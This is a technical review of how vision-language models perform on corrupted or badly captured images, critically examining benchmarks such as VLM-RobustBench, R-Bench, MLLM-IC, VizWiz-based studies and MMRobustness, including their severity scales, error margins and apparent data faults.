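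Raising the setting therefore makes questions harder on average. Saxena and colleagues stress that visual severity predicts difficulty poorly, but this finding rests largely on comparing one corruption at its low level with another at its high level. The low and high labels are not comparable across corruptions, as the two noise settings showed, and the paper reports no human ratings of how damaged the pictures look. The finding is still a useful warning for anyone who would approve a camera because its pictures look fine, but it does not refute the assumption that more of the same corruption does more harm. The relevant evidence on that assumption is the rows where difficulty does not rise with the setting.

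### What the mild settings do to a picture

The preprint lists only the smoothing width for glass blur, but a program that also scrambles pixels needs a limit on how far a pixel can move. If that limit stays fixed while the smoothing width increases, the stronger settings would undo part of the distortion from scrambling.

The size of this repair can be estimated. Suppose that the scrambling adds an independent error to each pixel. Smoothing averages neighbouring errors, so they partly cancel, and the share of the error that survives is the square root of the sum of the squared smoothing weights:

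| Level | Smoothing width, pixels | Scrambling error left | Loss on MMBench, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 64% | 8.4 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 31% | 6.9 |
| High | 1.3 | 22% | 5.6 |

The settings rank in the same order by loss as by leftover error. This match is only suggestive, because real scrambling errors cluster along edges and are not independent. If the explanation is correct, the low setting is the harshest in the way that affects the models, and the labels for glass blur are in the wrong order. Repeating the test with fixed smoothing and varying distance would show whether the loss rises with distance.

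Solarisation can make text nearly unreadable even at its "mild" setting. In its usual form it inverts every value above a threshold, here 200, 128 or 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. At the mild threshold of 200, a white page behind black text changes from 255 to 0, while the text stays at 0. The letters disappear into the black background, except for a faint outline where their edges were grey. A person could hardly read this either. The setting is mild only for pictures without bright areas, which it leaves unchanged.

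The same reasoning explains the dip in the table. White areas turn black at all three thresholds, so lowering the threshold from 200 to 128 changes little more in a chart or document, while a threshold of 64 also inverts the middle tones of photographs. Breaking down the solarisation losses by image type would test this, but the preprint gives breakdowns by question category only for all corruptions combined.

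For the elastic transform, the preprint lists only the strength $\alpha$, but the distance that pixels move also depends on how wide the smoothing of the random shifts is. For random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a smoothing width of $w$ pixels, the typical shift in each direction is

$$\text{shift} \approx 0.16\,\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

Assuming a width of 6 pixels, settings of 30, 80 and 180 would move pixels by about 0.8, 2.2 and 4.9 pixels. Doubling the width would halve these shifts. A five-pixel shift hardly affects the outline of a bus but would make small print illegible, so the increase in losses from 7.0 to 25.8 points may reflect the size of the text in MMBench more than the effect of bent shapes in general.

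### Upsampling and the patch explanation

Upsampling and the elastic transform did the most damage on MMBench, lowering scores by up to 33.9 and 28.8 points. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because vision encoders cut images into patches. In their account, scrambling, bending or interpolating a picture disrupts the patterns an encoder expects inside each patch, whereas changes in brightness, noise or compression leave the local layout intact. They ran no experiments on the encoders themselves to test this.

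Lost detail can't explain a 30-point drop under upsampling, even if the program shrinks the picture by a factor of six before enlarging it. The strongest downsampling is slightly harsher and lowers scores by only 5 to 10 points, depending on the family.

Enlargement artefacts are also an unlikely cause. Model families that preprocess images very differently lost similar amounts. Qwen3-VL, which adapts to the size of the image, lost 28.7 points, InternVL3.5 lost 30.6, and Gemma 3, which resizes every image to one fixed size, lost 32.1. Such different preprocessing would probably remove the artefacts to different degrees.

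The program may, as suggested earlier, crop each enlarged image to the original frame, which would affect all the models alike. The crop would leave 44%, 11% and 3% of the scene at the three levels, where the losses were 3.1, 15.3 and 29.6 points. The 3.1-point loss is smaller than one might expect with more than half the picture gone, though the main subject of a photograph is usually near the centre. The crop is an inference, which anyone with the code could check by comparing the size and framing of one image before and after enlarging. If the program does crop, the largest loss in the benchmark comes from removing the evidence, not from the models' sensitivity to interpolation.

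Other results fit the patch explanation better. Pixelation to 20% of the original size keeps more detail than downsampling to 15%, yet all four families lost more under pixelation. Gemma 3 lost 11.4 points under pixelation and 8.8 under downsampling, and InternVL3.5 lost 13.0 and 9.7. Pixelation leaves hard-edged blocks, and these false edges plausibly do harm beyond the loss of detail. The damage from barely visible glass blur also fits, since scrambling makes fine texture rough without hiding much.

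Under strong shot noise, Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points and InternVL3.5 lost 12.4, more than either family lost to glass blur at any level, although noise is supposed to leave patches readable. JPEG compression at quality 20 had almost no effect, although it leaves visible blocks and smears fine texture, which should also disturb patches. Familiarity could explain these results at least as well as patch disruption, because compressed images are common on the web, where models get much of their training data, and pixel-scrambled ones are rare. To separate the two explanations, one could compare the encoder's vectors for clean and corrupted patches, or train on glass-blurred images and see whether the drop in score disappears.

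### What fixed random seeds rule out

Saxena and colleagues checked, for each model and corruption, whether the loss ever shrank from one severity level to the next. It did in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They also computed Spearman's rank correlation between severity level and loss, which is 1 when the losses rise in order and −1 when they fall in order. It averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. According to the paper's text, equal losses don't count as violations of the severity order, but the rule in the table's caption would count them.

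If severity had no effect and the three losses came in random order, only one of the six possible orders would be rising, so 83% of cases would be violations and the average correlation would be zero. Both benchmarks do better than this baseline, MMBench by a wide margin.

Corruptions that have almost no effect also produce violations, because one or two questions decide the order of their three losses. On MMMU-Pro, 188 of the 378 combinations lost no more than one point even at the high level. If the order of their losses were random, they would produce about 157 of the roughly 212 observed violations. On MMBench, 94 such combinations would produce about 78 of the 114 violations. Ties and real trends smaller than one point would lower these estimates, but harmless corruptions could still account for most of the violations. These violations have no practical importance.

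The fixed random seeds that Saxena and colleagues cite are not enough to rule out chance. Randomness enters the experiment in three places, and a fixed seed affects each differently.

- **The model's choice of words.** The nine main models use deterministic decoding, so the same input should produce the same answer. Chance plays no part here.
- **The corruption.** Each question's number determines the seed for its noise pattern or for the position of the black patches. Every model therefore sees the same damaged image, which makes comparisons between models fairer. The seed also doesn't depend on the level, so the three levels of a noise can share one random pattern, which makes comparisons between levels steadier. But another seed would place a patch over a different part of the bus, and the experiment has only one draw.
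- **The choice of questions.** A seed of 42 selected the fifth of each benchmark, and a seed of 43 would have selected other questions.

A single test at the low level of corruption usually can't distinguish a mild loss from no loss, let alone rank two mild losses. At that level on MMBench, corruption turned an average of 1.79% of answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, for an average loss of only 0.7 points. With 869 questions, the loss in a single test has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. On MMMU-Pro, the average loss is 0.4 points and the margin is at least 1.7 points.

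Agreement among the nine models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them answered the same questions about the same corrupted images. An unusual set of questions would skew all nine results in the same direction.

The accuracy loss from glass blur is clearly more than chance. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the low setting changed 10.6% of answers from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right, a net loss of 8.2 points with a margin of error of about 2.4. The low setting also reduced accuracy more than the high one in every model family's average. Gemma 3, for example, lost 10.7 points at the low setting and 5.5 at the high one. Testing the remaining 3,460 MMBench questions would be the obvious way to check the other results, and resampling the existing answers would require no new model runs.

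### When damaged images seem to help

Xing and colleagues describe a "visual-quality paradox", in which accuracy sometimes rises when images get worse. They tested five synthetic corruptions (Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog) on five benchmarks, including MathVista (mathematical questions about figures), ScienceQA, and TextVQA (questions that require reading text in photographs). The main models were LLaVA-1.5 (2023), LLaVA-1.6 (early 2024) and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL (2025).

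Their tables give one score for each corruption without naming its severity. The changes below are averages over the five corruptions, in points:

| Model | MathVista | ScienceQA, questions with images | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +1.08 | −0.29 | −3.11 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | +1.52 | +0.35 | −7.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −4.58 | −3.23 | −14.02 |

The gains came from the two older models, which answered only 23.3% and 26.5% of MathVista questions correctly on clean images. Qwen2.5-VL started at 61.6%, and no corruption raised its score on any of the benchmarks. The newer models that Saxena and colleagues tested show the same pattern. The corruptions that helped on MMBench raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, and Saxena and colleagues write that gains of this size may be noise.

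Most of the LLaVA gains also amount to a small number of questions. The ScienceQA scores move in steps of about 0.05 points, which implies roughly 2,000 questions, so the gain of 0.35 points is about seven questions. On MathVista, noise raised the accuracy of another model, Phi-3-Vision, from 8.1% to 13.5% in the logical-reasoning category. Every score in that category is a multiple of 1/37, so the increase is two questions out of 37.

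LLaVA-1.6's gain on MathVista under fog, from 26.5% to 30.7%, is harder to dismiss as noise. The one-decimal scores suggest that the test had 1,000 questions, in which case the model answered 42 more correctly. Even if fog changed whether the model was right on 20% of the 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be under three points. But this is the largest gain among more than a hundred comparisons, and the largest of many noisy numbers is usually too high.

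Xing and colleagues propose that degradation makes the model concentrate on the relevant part of an image. They tested this with relative attention, which measures how strongly each image region influences the answer to a question, divided by its influence when the model has to describe the image in general:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x, v) = \frac{A(x, v)}{A(x', v)}$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the question and $x'$ the instruction to write a general description. The entropy of this map is high when attention spreads over the whole image and low when it concentrates in a few places. For LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, entropy generally fell as the corruption grew stronger.

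Concentrated attention may fall on the wrong part of an image, and ScienceQA offers only weak evidence that it improves answers. LLaVA-1.5's average score on the benchmark's image questions fell under corruption. Noise and the two blurs raised the score by 0.2 to 0.7 points, while snow and fog lowered it by about 1.4. If concentration improved the answers, snow and fog should have raised the score too.

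Xing and colleagues' other piece of evidence uses the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state at each layer into the words it would predict from that state. At one image token in a picture of a germinating plant, the last layer predicted "plants" when the picture was noisy and irrelevant words when it was clean. They acknowledge that the technique doesn't directly measure visual understanding, and this example covers only one token in one picture.

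Some results suggest faults in the experiment. For Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, all 40 scores under fog, including every subcategory, are identical to the clean scores. Most likely, the fog was never applied to the images or somebody copied the clean scores. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.00 on ScienceQA's image questions every time image-restoration programs had cleaned up the corrupted images, far below chance. This weakens the paper's conclusion that restoration often fails to help.

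The clean scores aren't stable either. On the cognition part of MME, another general benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 has a clean score of 357.85 in the table of corruptions but 316.43 in the table for Xing and colleagues' proposed remedy, which adjusts the sharpness of each image and retunes part of the encoder during use. Its score with Gaussian noise is 341.78, lower than the first clean score but higher than the second.

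A simpler reading is that corruption reshuffles answers about which the model was unsure. Suppose that a model's clean accuracy is $a$ and that corruption makes it guess afresh on a random share $r$ of the questions, with a chance $g$ of guessing right. Its expected accuracy becomes

$$a' = a + r\,(g - a)$$

If distortion makes a model guess on more questions, its expected score rises if it was below chance and barely changes if it was close to chance. If the questions have four options, Phi-3-Vision's 8.1% on logical reasoning is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so more guessing would raise its score without improving its perception of the images. For a model at 90%, more guessing almost always lowers the score.

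Saxena and colleagues' counts of changed answers fit this reading. On MMMU-Pro, where the nine models scored between 31% and 42%, low-severity corruption corrected nearly as many answers (1.74%) as it spoiled (2.16%). The share of corrected answers rose to 2.31% and then 2.82% as severity increased. Automatic contrast adjustment had almost no effect on the average score, but it changed whether the models were right on 0.9% of the questions.

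Corruption also raises scores less often when a model is more accurate. The Qwen3-VL models beat their clean MMMU-Pro score in 42.1% of corrupted settings when they answered directly, but in 27.8% when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter version's clean score from 35.2% to 50.0%, and its average loss under corruption from about 0.5 to 3.8 points.

Corruption may still help on particular images. Slight blur, for example, could plausibly suppress a distracting texture. Repeating each corruption with several seeds, and the clean run with slightly reworded prompts, would show for each question whether the corruption helped or the model was unsure. If noise really helps, the model should answer correctly under most noise patterns, whereas an unsure model's answer should keep changing, including on the clean image.

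## Synthetic distortions compared with real capture

When testers corrupt a clean image synthetically, they can choose the strength of the corruption and compare a model's results on the two versions. A photograph blurred by a shaky hand is more representative of what users send, but it usually has no sharp version, so testers can only compare it with sharp photographs of other things.

Real faults also tend to occur together and depend on the conditions of capture. A photograph taken at night may be dark, noisy and blurred at once, and it shows headlights and lit windows rather than a daytime street.

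For some of its corruption types, *R-Bench* uses a method between synthetic distortion and real capture, photographing the same scene twice, once well and once badly.

### The same scene photographed twice

The 33 corruption types in *R-Bench* follow an image through seven steps from the scene to the model. The last two columns give average scores on distorted images, from 0 to 1, for GPT-4o and for people:

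| Step | Corruption types | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | motion blur, glare, darkness, obstacle in front of the subject | 0.578 | 0.625 |
| Camera | lens blur, low resolution, obstacle on the lens, shaking | 0.572 | 0.602 |
| Analogue-to-digital conversion | four kinds of noise, clock jitter | 0.614 | 0.675 |
| Encoding | JPEG, JPEG2000, WebP, fewer colours, fewer grey levels | 0.656 | 0.663 |
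| Transmission | blocks of pixels swapped, repeated, lost or filled in | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| Decoding | two saturation errors, three brightness errors | 0.620 | 0.708 |
| Enhancement | smoothing, two colour errors, neural denoising, excess sharpness or contrast | 0.634 | 0.692 |

For the captured degradations, the team mounted a camera on a small mobile robot and drove it through rooms, streets and garages. For each pair, the robot took a good photograph, then the operators immediately introduced a fault, for example by shaking the camera or covering part of the lens, and took a second one. Experts discarded pairs that differed too little.

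R-Bench calls five of its 33 corruption types "wild": glare, darkness, the two kinds of obstacle, and shaking. The team simulated everything outside its in-the-wild data in Matlab, but it uses that label sometimes for these five types and sometimes for all of the first two steps. It is therefore unclear whether a camera captured the motion blur, lens blur and low resolution, and between 25 and 28 of the types are synthetic. An overall R-Bench score mostly measures synthetic corruption, though researchers often cite the benchmark as a test of real-world damage.

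The test has 1,485 questions, split equally among multiple choice, short answers and captions. Each question is paired with a clean image and a distorted one, which gives the 2,970 pairs the team reports. The clean images come from the robot and from seven existing datasets, including COCO and MMBench. The team kept existing questions that its annotators could answer, rewrote the rest, and wrote new ones for the robot's photographs.

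These counts imply that each question has a single distorted image, with one corruption at one strength. Each distorted image is paired with its clean version, but no two corruption types share an image or a question. Each type has about 45 questions.

### GPT-4o against five people

The team tested 20 models, none newer than 2024. The human baseline came from five people who saw examples of every corruption before they took the test. GPT-4o ranked first among the models. It averaged 0.621 on distorted images across the three tasks, compared with 0.671 for people.

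GPT-4o has two reported multiple-choice scores. It scores 0.735 in the comparison with people, who score 0.909, and averages 0.777 over the three strengths in the ranking of all 20 models. GPT-4o's two scores differ by about 21 questions out of 495. The lower score is the right one to compare with the human score because GPT-4o's scores by step and by group average 0.621, which is consistent with 0.735 but not with 0.777. The higher score is the right one to compare with later models because later reports quote it.

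Faults at the moment of capture lowered scores the most. On the "wild" group, GPT-4o scored 0.533 and people scored 0.629. GPT-4o scored between 0.604 and 0.666 on the other six groups. Most of the other models also scored lowest on the first two steps. The researchers suggest that the models' training data included compressed and partly masked pictures but few with capture faults.

Some of the gap could come from the pictures and questions themselves. The robot's photographs and the questions about them were new, whereas COCO has been public for a decade and is common training material. The experts also threw out captured pairs with only slight damage.

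The human scores help to separate these effects. Weighting each group by its number of corruption types reproduces both published averages, and on that basis the "wild" group compares with the other 28 types as follows:

| | "Wild" group | All other types | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.533 | 0.637 | 0.104 |
| People | 0.629 | 0.679 | 0.050 |

People also scored lower on the captured photographs, by about half as much as GPT-4o did. Harder questions could explain this, as could faults that hide things from anyone, such as darkness and obstacles. Either way, that half of the gap isn't a weakness specific to the model. The remaining 0.054 is based on about 225 questions. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is a guess, the standard error is near 0.03, so the remaining gap may be real but could also be chance.

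People scored 0.602 on camera faults and 0.713 on transmission faults, and harder questions look like a better explanation for this gap than image damage. Damage probably doesn't account for much of it, because human scores hardly changed with the strength of the corruption. They were 0.671, 0.670 and 0.672 at low, middle and high strength, even though the team defined high strength as severe enough to mislead people, for instance about how many people are in the picture. GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.644 to 0.615 and then 0.604.

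A direct check would compare scores on the robot's undistorted photographs with scores on the other undistorted images. The comparison with people leaves out undistorted images because people almost always answered correctly on them.

The ranking of the 20 models also has a problem with its strength levels. Each multiple-choice score must be a whole number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Most models' scores fit 170 questions at low strength, 161 at middle and 164 at high, or 495 in total. For six models, including GPT-4o, the scores fit only if two of the columns are swapped. GPT-4o's printed middle score of 0.7744 is 127 out of 164, and its printed high score of 0.7391 is 119 out of 161, so it apparently did better at high strength than at middle strength. In all six cases, the printed scores fall where the scores matched to the question counts would rise. Whatever the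 cause, the table makes the decline with strength look more regular than it was. The average over the three strengths is unaffected.

*R-Bench* also correlated the 20 models' scores across its steps and groups, and the camera step and the "wild" group differed most from the others. A model's rank under simulated noise or compression is thus a weaker guide to its rank under captured faults than to its rank under other simulated ones. When the 33 corruption types were compared individually, five stood apart from the rest. Three were glare, darkness and shaking, but the other two, lost blocks and filled-in blocks, are simulated, so the difference between captured and simulated corruptions doesn't fully explain the results.

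### Newer models on the same test

Most later reports quote only one number from the benchmark. It is the multiple-choice score on distorted images, averaged over the three strengths, according to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024). The fullest list is in *InternVL3.5* (2025), from which these scores come, apart from the human one:

| Model | Score, % |
|---|---|
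| People, from R-Bench | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 77.7 |
| InternVL3 78B | 77.4 |
| InternVL3.5 241B | 75.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.6 |

With 495 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost four points, so the top three models are effectively tied. None of the open models from 2025 clearly beat GPT-4o, the newest closed model listed, and all of them scored at least 13 points below people.

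*R-Bench* describes its clean counterparts and systematic control of severity at length, although *CLEAR*, the MMD-Bench paper, says it has neither. The criticism does apply to the single R-Bench score that is usually cited, which leaves out the clean images and merges the distortion strengths.

A much higher score arrived in June 2026. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, trained a model to redraw a damaged image as a clean one and then answer with both images in view. They report an overall score of 0.740, above the 0.635 of GPT-4o in the original ranking and even above the 0.671 of people. The average over tasks hides where the lead comes from:

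| Task | Robust-U1 | GPT-4o, from the ranking | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.909 |
| Short answers | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.678 |
| Captions | 0.799 | 0.414 | 0.425 |

All of the model's lead over GPT-4o comes from captions, on which it scored nearly twice as high as people. The judge rewards coverage of the reference caption, so training more likely taught the model to write captions in the style of the references. A more lenient judge is an unlikely reason, because Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored between 0.33 and 0.38 on captions in the same test, which is normal for this benchmark. On multiple choice, the model scores above BAGEL, the model the team started from, which averages 0.652, but below GPT-4o. The gains also may not carry over to faults from real capture, because Tang and colleagues began by training the model to undo the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C,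 and most of the corruptions in the test are also synthetic.

### Whether synthetic blur resembles real blur

Qiu and colleagues, who built MLLM-IC, compared one of its 40 synthetic corruptions, motion blur, with real blur. They used RealBlur, a collection of sharp and really blurred photographs. They applied the synthetic blur, at the second of five severities, to 4,913 of the sharp images and measured how far apart the sharp, synthetically blurred and really blurred sets were.

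Their measure was the Fréchet inception distance. A neural network trained to classify images turns every picture into a list of numbers, called features. Each set of pictures then has an average, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. The distance between two sets is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

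It is 0 when the two sets have the same average and covariance. The results were:

| Sets compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and synthetic blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp and synthetic blur | 26.8 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruption is a faithful approximation of real effects, although they also call the gap between the two uncertain and their study preliminary. The FID scores support a weaker conclusion. FID is a squared distance, so the fair comparison is between square roots, which are 4.0 between real and synthetic blur, 4.8 between real blur and sharp photographs, and 5.2 between synthetic blur and sharp photographs. Real blur is therefore only about a sixth nearer to synthetic blur than to sharp photographs. If synthetic blur changed the features in the same direction as real blur and went slightly further, the two would be about 0.4 apart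 instead of 4.0. Part of the 4.0 is an artefact, because FID comes out too high for sets of a few thousand images. The distance between two random halves of the real blurred photographs would show roughly how large that part is.

Even a perfect FID match would not show that models lose the same answers on synthetic and real images, because FID compares whole collections and involves no questions. If real camera shake smears the number on a bus and the program smears it slightly less, a model might read only the synthetic version. The two collections could then have almost identical features and still give different accuracy. *R-Bench* provides evidence that image statistics can be a poor guide to model errors. It measured light, contrast, colour, blur and detail, and rated image quality automatically. Blur and noise changed the images most by these measures, but camera faults and the "wild"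 group, which changed them much less, lowered the models' scores most.

RealBlur would allow a better test because it has both sharp and blurred photographs of its scenes. Someone could write questions about the sharp photographs, ask them again about the real and synthetic blur, and compare how far accuracy drops and which questions the model no longer answers correctly. For a later version of MLLM-IC, Qiu and colleagues plan a validation set of real noise, blur, rain and other weather drawn from several collections of this kind. GPT-4o would write the questions and human experts would correct its mistakes. Because GPT-4o is also one of the models they test, it may do better on these questions than other models would.

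### Photographs taken by blind people

VizWiz is the best-known collection of naturally bad photographs with questions. Blind and visually impaired people took the pictures with their phones and asked the questions aloud. It has more than 31,000 image-question pairs, each with ten crowdsourced answers, according to *V-ITI* (2025). Many questions have no answer because the picture missed what the person wanted to know about. In an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, only 46% were legible.

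In a second dataset built on these pictures, five crowdworkers labelled each image for blur, bad framing, rotation, obstruction, and too much or too little light, and could also mark it as unrecognisable. The labels can be used to sort the pictures by fault, but they don't provide clean versions.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, used the labels to compare good and bad photographs of household products. They kept only photographs that at least three of the five crowdworkers could describe and in which the researchers themselves could identify the product. Every remaining question therefore had an answer that a sighted person could find, which is often not true of synthetic tests. This left 729 photographs without faults and 1,130 with them. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "Diet Coke" for a can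 of Coke Zero was wrong. Four researchers judged all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them or which faults the photograph had.

These are the shares of products that each model identified correctly, in percent:

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
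| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| All three faults | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| All faulty photographs | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

The two closed models lost about 24 points, and the two open models lost 42 and 51. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better. These losses are many times larger than the average 4.5-point drop under the strongest synthetic corruptions in VLM-RobustBench. Realism is one possible reason for the gap, and the type of question is another. Naming the exact variety of a soup requires reading small print, which blur destroys first, while many MMBench questions concern large objects and offer answer options, so a model can guess.

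The good and bad photographs also show different products. Rounded labels, as on cans and bottles, appear in 47% of the good photographs and 29% of the bad ones. This difference seems to matter little, because in the bad set GPT-4.1 identified 77.1% of products with only a rounded label and 73.9% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. The bad photographs may still show more obscure brands, but for that alone to explain GPT-4.1's fall from 98.5% to 74.9%, about a quarter of the products in them would have to be unfamiliar to a model that recognised nearly all the products in the good photographs. Most of the drop is probably due to the faults.

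The data also allow a direct test of synthetic corruption. Garg and colleagues suggest degrading the good photographs by program and evaluating models on both these and the bad photographs. If a model's score fell about as much on synthetic blur as on photographs labelled blurred, under the same scoring rule, synthetic blur would be an acceptable substitute for this use.

The most common single fault was bad framing, where part of the product is outside the picture, and none of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions simulates it. VLM-RobustBench does include rotation, which was not among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench. But Molmo identified the product in barely a third of the 55 rotated photographs, while GPT-4.1 identified it in 89%. The figures are rough because there are so few photographs, but the gap between the models is much larger than chance would explain.

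Nearly 60% of the faulty photographs had more than one fault, whereas most synthetic suites test one at a time. The single-fault results can still predict the combined one fairly well. Take the accuracy retained under each fault alone, multiply the three figures, and multiply the result by the accuracy on good photographs. For GPT-4.1 that gives

$$98.5\% \times 0.795 \times 0.849 \times 0.905 \approx 60\%$$

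and the measured figure for photographs with all three faults is 63.6%. The predictions for Gemini, Llama and Molmo are 58%, 26% and 12%, against measured values of 65%, 27% and 16%. Adding up the three drops would do much worse, predicting 4% for Llama and a negative number for Molmo. Each fault seems to remove a roughly constant share of the right answers that remain, and slightly less than that when the photograph is already bad. The strength of each fault varies between photographs, so the agreement may be partly luck. If it held for other tasks, testers could estimate the effect of a dark, shaken and badly compressed picture from tests of darkness, shake and compression alone.

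## Image-text retrieval with corrupted images

In image-text retrieval, the pool of candidates that the model ranks for each query is called the gallery. In image-to-text retrieval the query is a picture and the gallery holds captions, and in text-to-image retrieval it is the other way round. The usual measure is Recall@K, the share of queries for which a right item ranks among the first K. If $r_i$ is the rank of the best-placed right item for query $i$, then for $N$ queries

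$$\mathrm{Recall@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le K]$$

Here is an invented example, in which the query is a street photograph and the first caption is the right one:

| Caption | Similarity, clean photo | Similarity, blurred photo |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an umbrella boards the number 47 bus | 0.34 (1st) | 0.22 (6th) |
| A red bus passes a row of shops | 0.31 | 0.27 (1st) |
| A red bus stands in a station | 0.30 | 0.26 |
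| People wait at a bus stop | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| A red lorry turns at a junction | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Traffic on a wet street | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Before the blur this query counts towards Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10. After it, the query counts only towards Recall@10.

In *SPARC*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the query images from CLIP and found that similarity fell more for the correct captions than for the strongest wrong candidates, because the correct captions depended on details that were hidden. They also tested queries that CLIP had matched correctly and whose subject category, such as "bus", a simple classifier could identify from CLIP's vectors. When they hid half the image or deleted half the words, 22–31% of these queries lost their correct top match even though the classifier could still identify the category.

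### No text to fall back on

Image-text retrieval has no question whose wording could give the answer away. With 5,000 photographs and five captions for each, a model that gets no information from the image ranks a correct caption first about once in 5,000 tries. Scores can therefore fall almost to zero, and chance accuracy is too low to hide the effect of corruption.

The score also depends on the other captions in the gallery. If the gallery in the example held only the first and last captions, the right caption for the blurred photo would still score 0.01 below the wrong one, but with a slightly milder blur it would rank first. With a thousand bus captions, even that milder blur could push the right caption far down the list. Mao and colleagues' figures for an unmodified CLIP model are consistent with this. When the masked area at the centre of each query image grew from a quarter to three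 quarters of the image, Recall@1 fell from 54.1% to 17.5% on Flickr30K and from 27.7% to 4.4% on COCO. The steps between scores imply that the Flickr30K test set has 1,000 images and the COCO test set has 5,000. The photographs also differ, so gallery size may explain only part of the gap.

### MMRobustness, the forerunner

The first broad suite of this kind was MMRobustness, from *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models Under Distribution Shift*, which appeared in December 2022. Its five tasks are:

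| Task | Data | What the team corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text retrieval | Flickr30K, COCO | Images or captions |
| Visual reasoning: is a statement about two photos true? | NLVR2 | Images or statements |
| Visual entailment: does a photo support a sentence, contradict it or neither? | SNLI-VE | Images or sentences |
| Captioning | COCO | Images |
| Generating images from captions | COCO | Captions |

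The 17 image perturbations, each applied at five severities, are the 15 from ImageNet-C, speckle noise, and a style transfer that gives the photo another picture's texture. The 16 text perturbations include typing errors, deleted or swapped words, and rewritten sentences. A program compares each altered sentence with the original and, if the meaning has changed too much, generates another, trying up to 100 times.

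Ten volunteers each checked 5,000 altered pairs and judged that 99% still belonged together. This is good evidence that the labels remain valid, but it does not show that a person could pick the right caption for a damaged photo out of thousands, which is the harder task the models face.

The suite's summary measure is the MultiModal Impact score, the relative loss from the clean score $s_c$ to the perturbed score $s_p$:

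$$\mathrm{MMI} = \frac{s_c - s_p}{s_c}$$

This is one minus accuracy retained, so lower is better. For retrieval, $s$ is RSUM, the sum of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 in both directions, with a maximum of 600. These are RSUM scores on COCO, averaged over the severities, for CLIP without further training and for BLIP after training on retrieval:

| Perturbation | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 394.5 | about 516 |
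| Zoom blur | 294.6 | 291.6 |
| Snow | 294.7 | 432.8 |
| Pixelation | 308.2 | 404.7 |
| Style transfer | 314.9 | 402.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 363.0 | 471.9 |
| JPEG compression | 388.0 | 499.6 |
| Glass blur | 391.6 | 507.2 |
| Brightness | 391.9 | 506.8 |

BLIP's clean score can be calculated from its average score under text perturbations and the corresponding impact score. Zoom blur did the most damage to most models, and glass blur and brightness did the least.

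The team argues that the perturbations have similar effects on image quality, so the differences in retrieval must come from the type of perturbation. Two measures of how far a perturbed image is from the original support this for zoom blur and glass blur. At the highest severity, the two blurs score almost the same on both measures, yet one ruins retrieval and the other barely affects it.

Image size is one likely reason zoom blur and glass blur affect retrieval differently. Zoom blur averages copies of the photo enlarged by up to 33%, so a point 200 pixels from the centre smears over as many as 66 pixels. Shrinking the photo leaves the smear just as wide relative to the picture. Glass blur moves pixels by at most four positions. If it is applied to the full-size photo, shrinking the photo to the small input of a model like CLIP would remove most of the distortion. Models that read images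 at native resolution would keep the distortion, which may be why glass blur did more harm in VLM-RobustBench.

RSUM also understates the drop in Recall@1. On Flickr30K, BLIP's RSUM was 27% lower under zoom blur than under the brightness change. For image queries, its Recall@1 was 41% lower (56.2% against 95.6%), while its Recall@10 was only 19% lower.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models Under Distribution Shift* concludes that models are more sensitive to image perturbations than to text perturbations. CLIP without further training is an exception. Its performance fell by 6.5% under image perturbations and 7.8% under text perturbations on Flickr30K, and by 11.2% and 13.4% on COCO. BLIP was the most robust model to text perturbations. The paper also names it the most robust to image perturbations, but CLIP lost less on Flickr30K (6.5% against 9.2%) and about the same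 on COCO.

### The other four tasks

Zoom blur hurt performance more than any other image perturbation in captioning, visual entailment and, for most models, visual reasoning. Two sets of results need correcting or checking before anyone relies on them.

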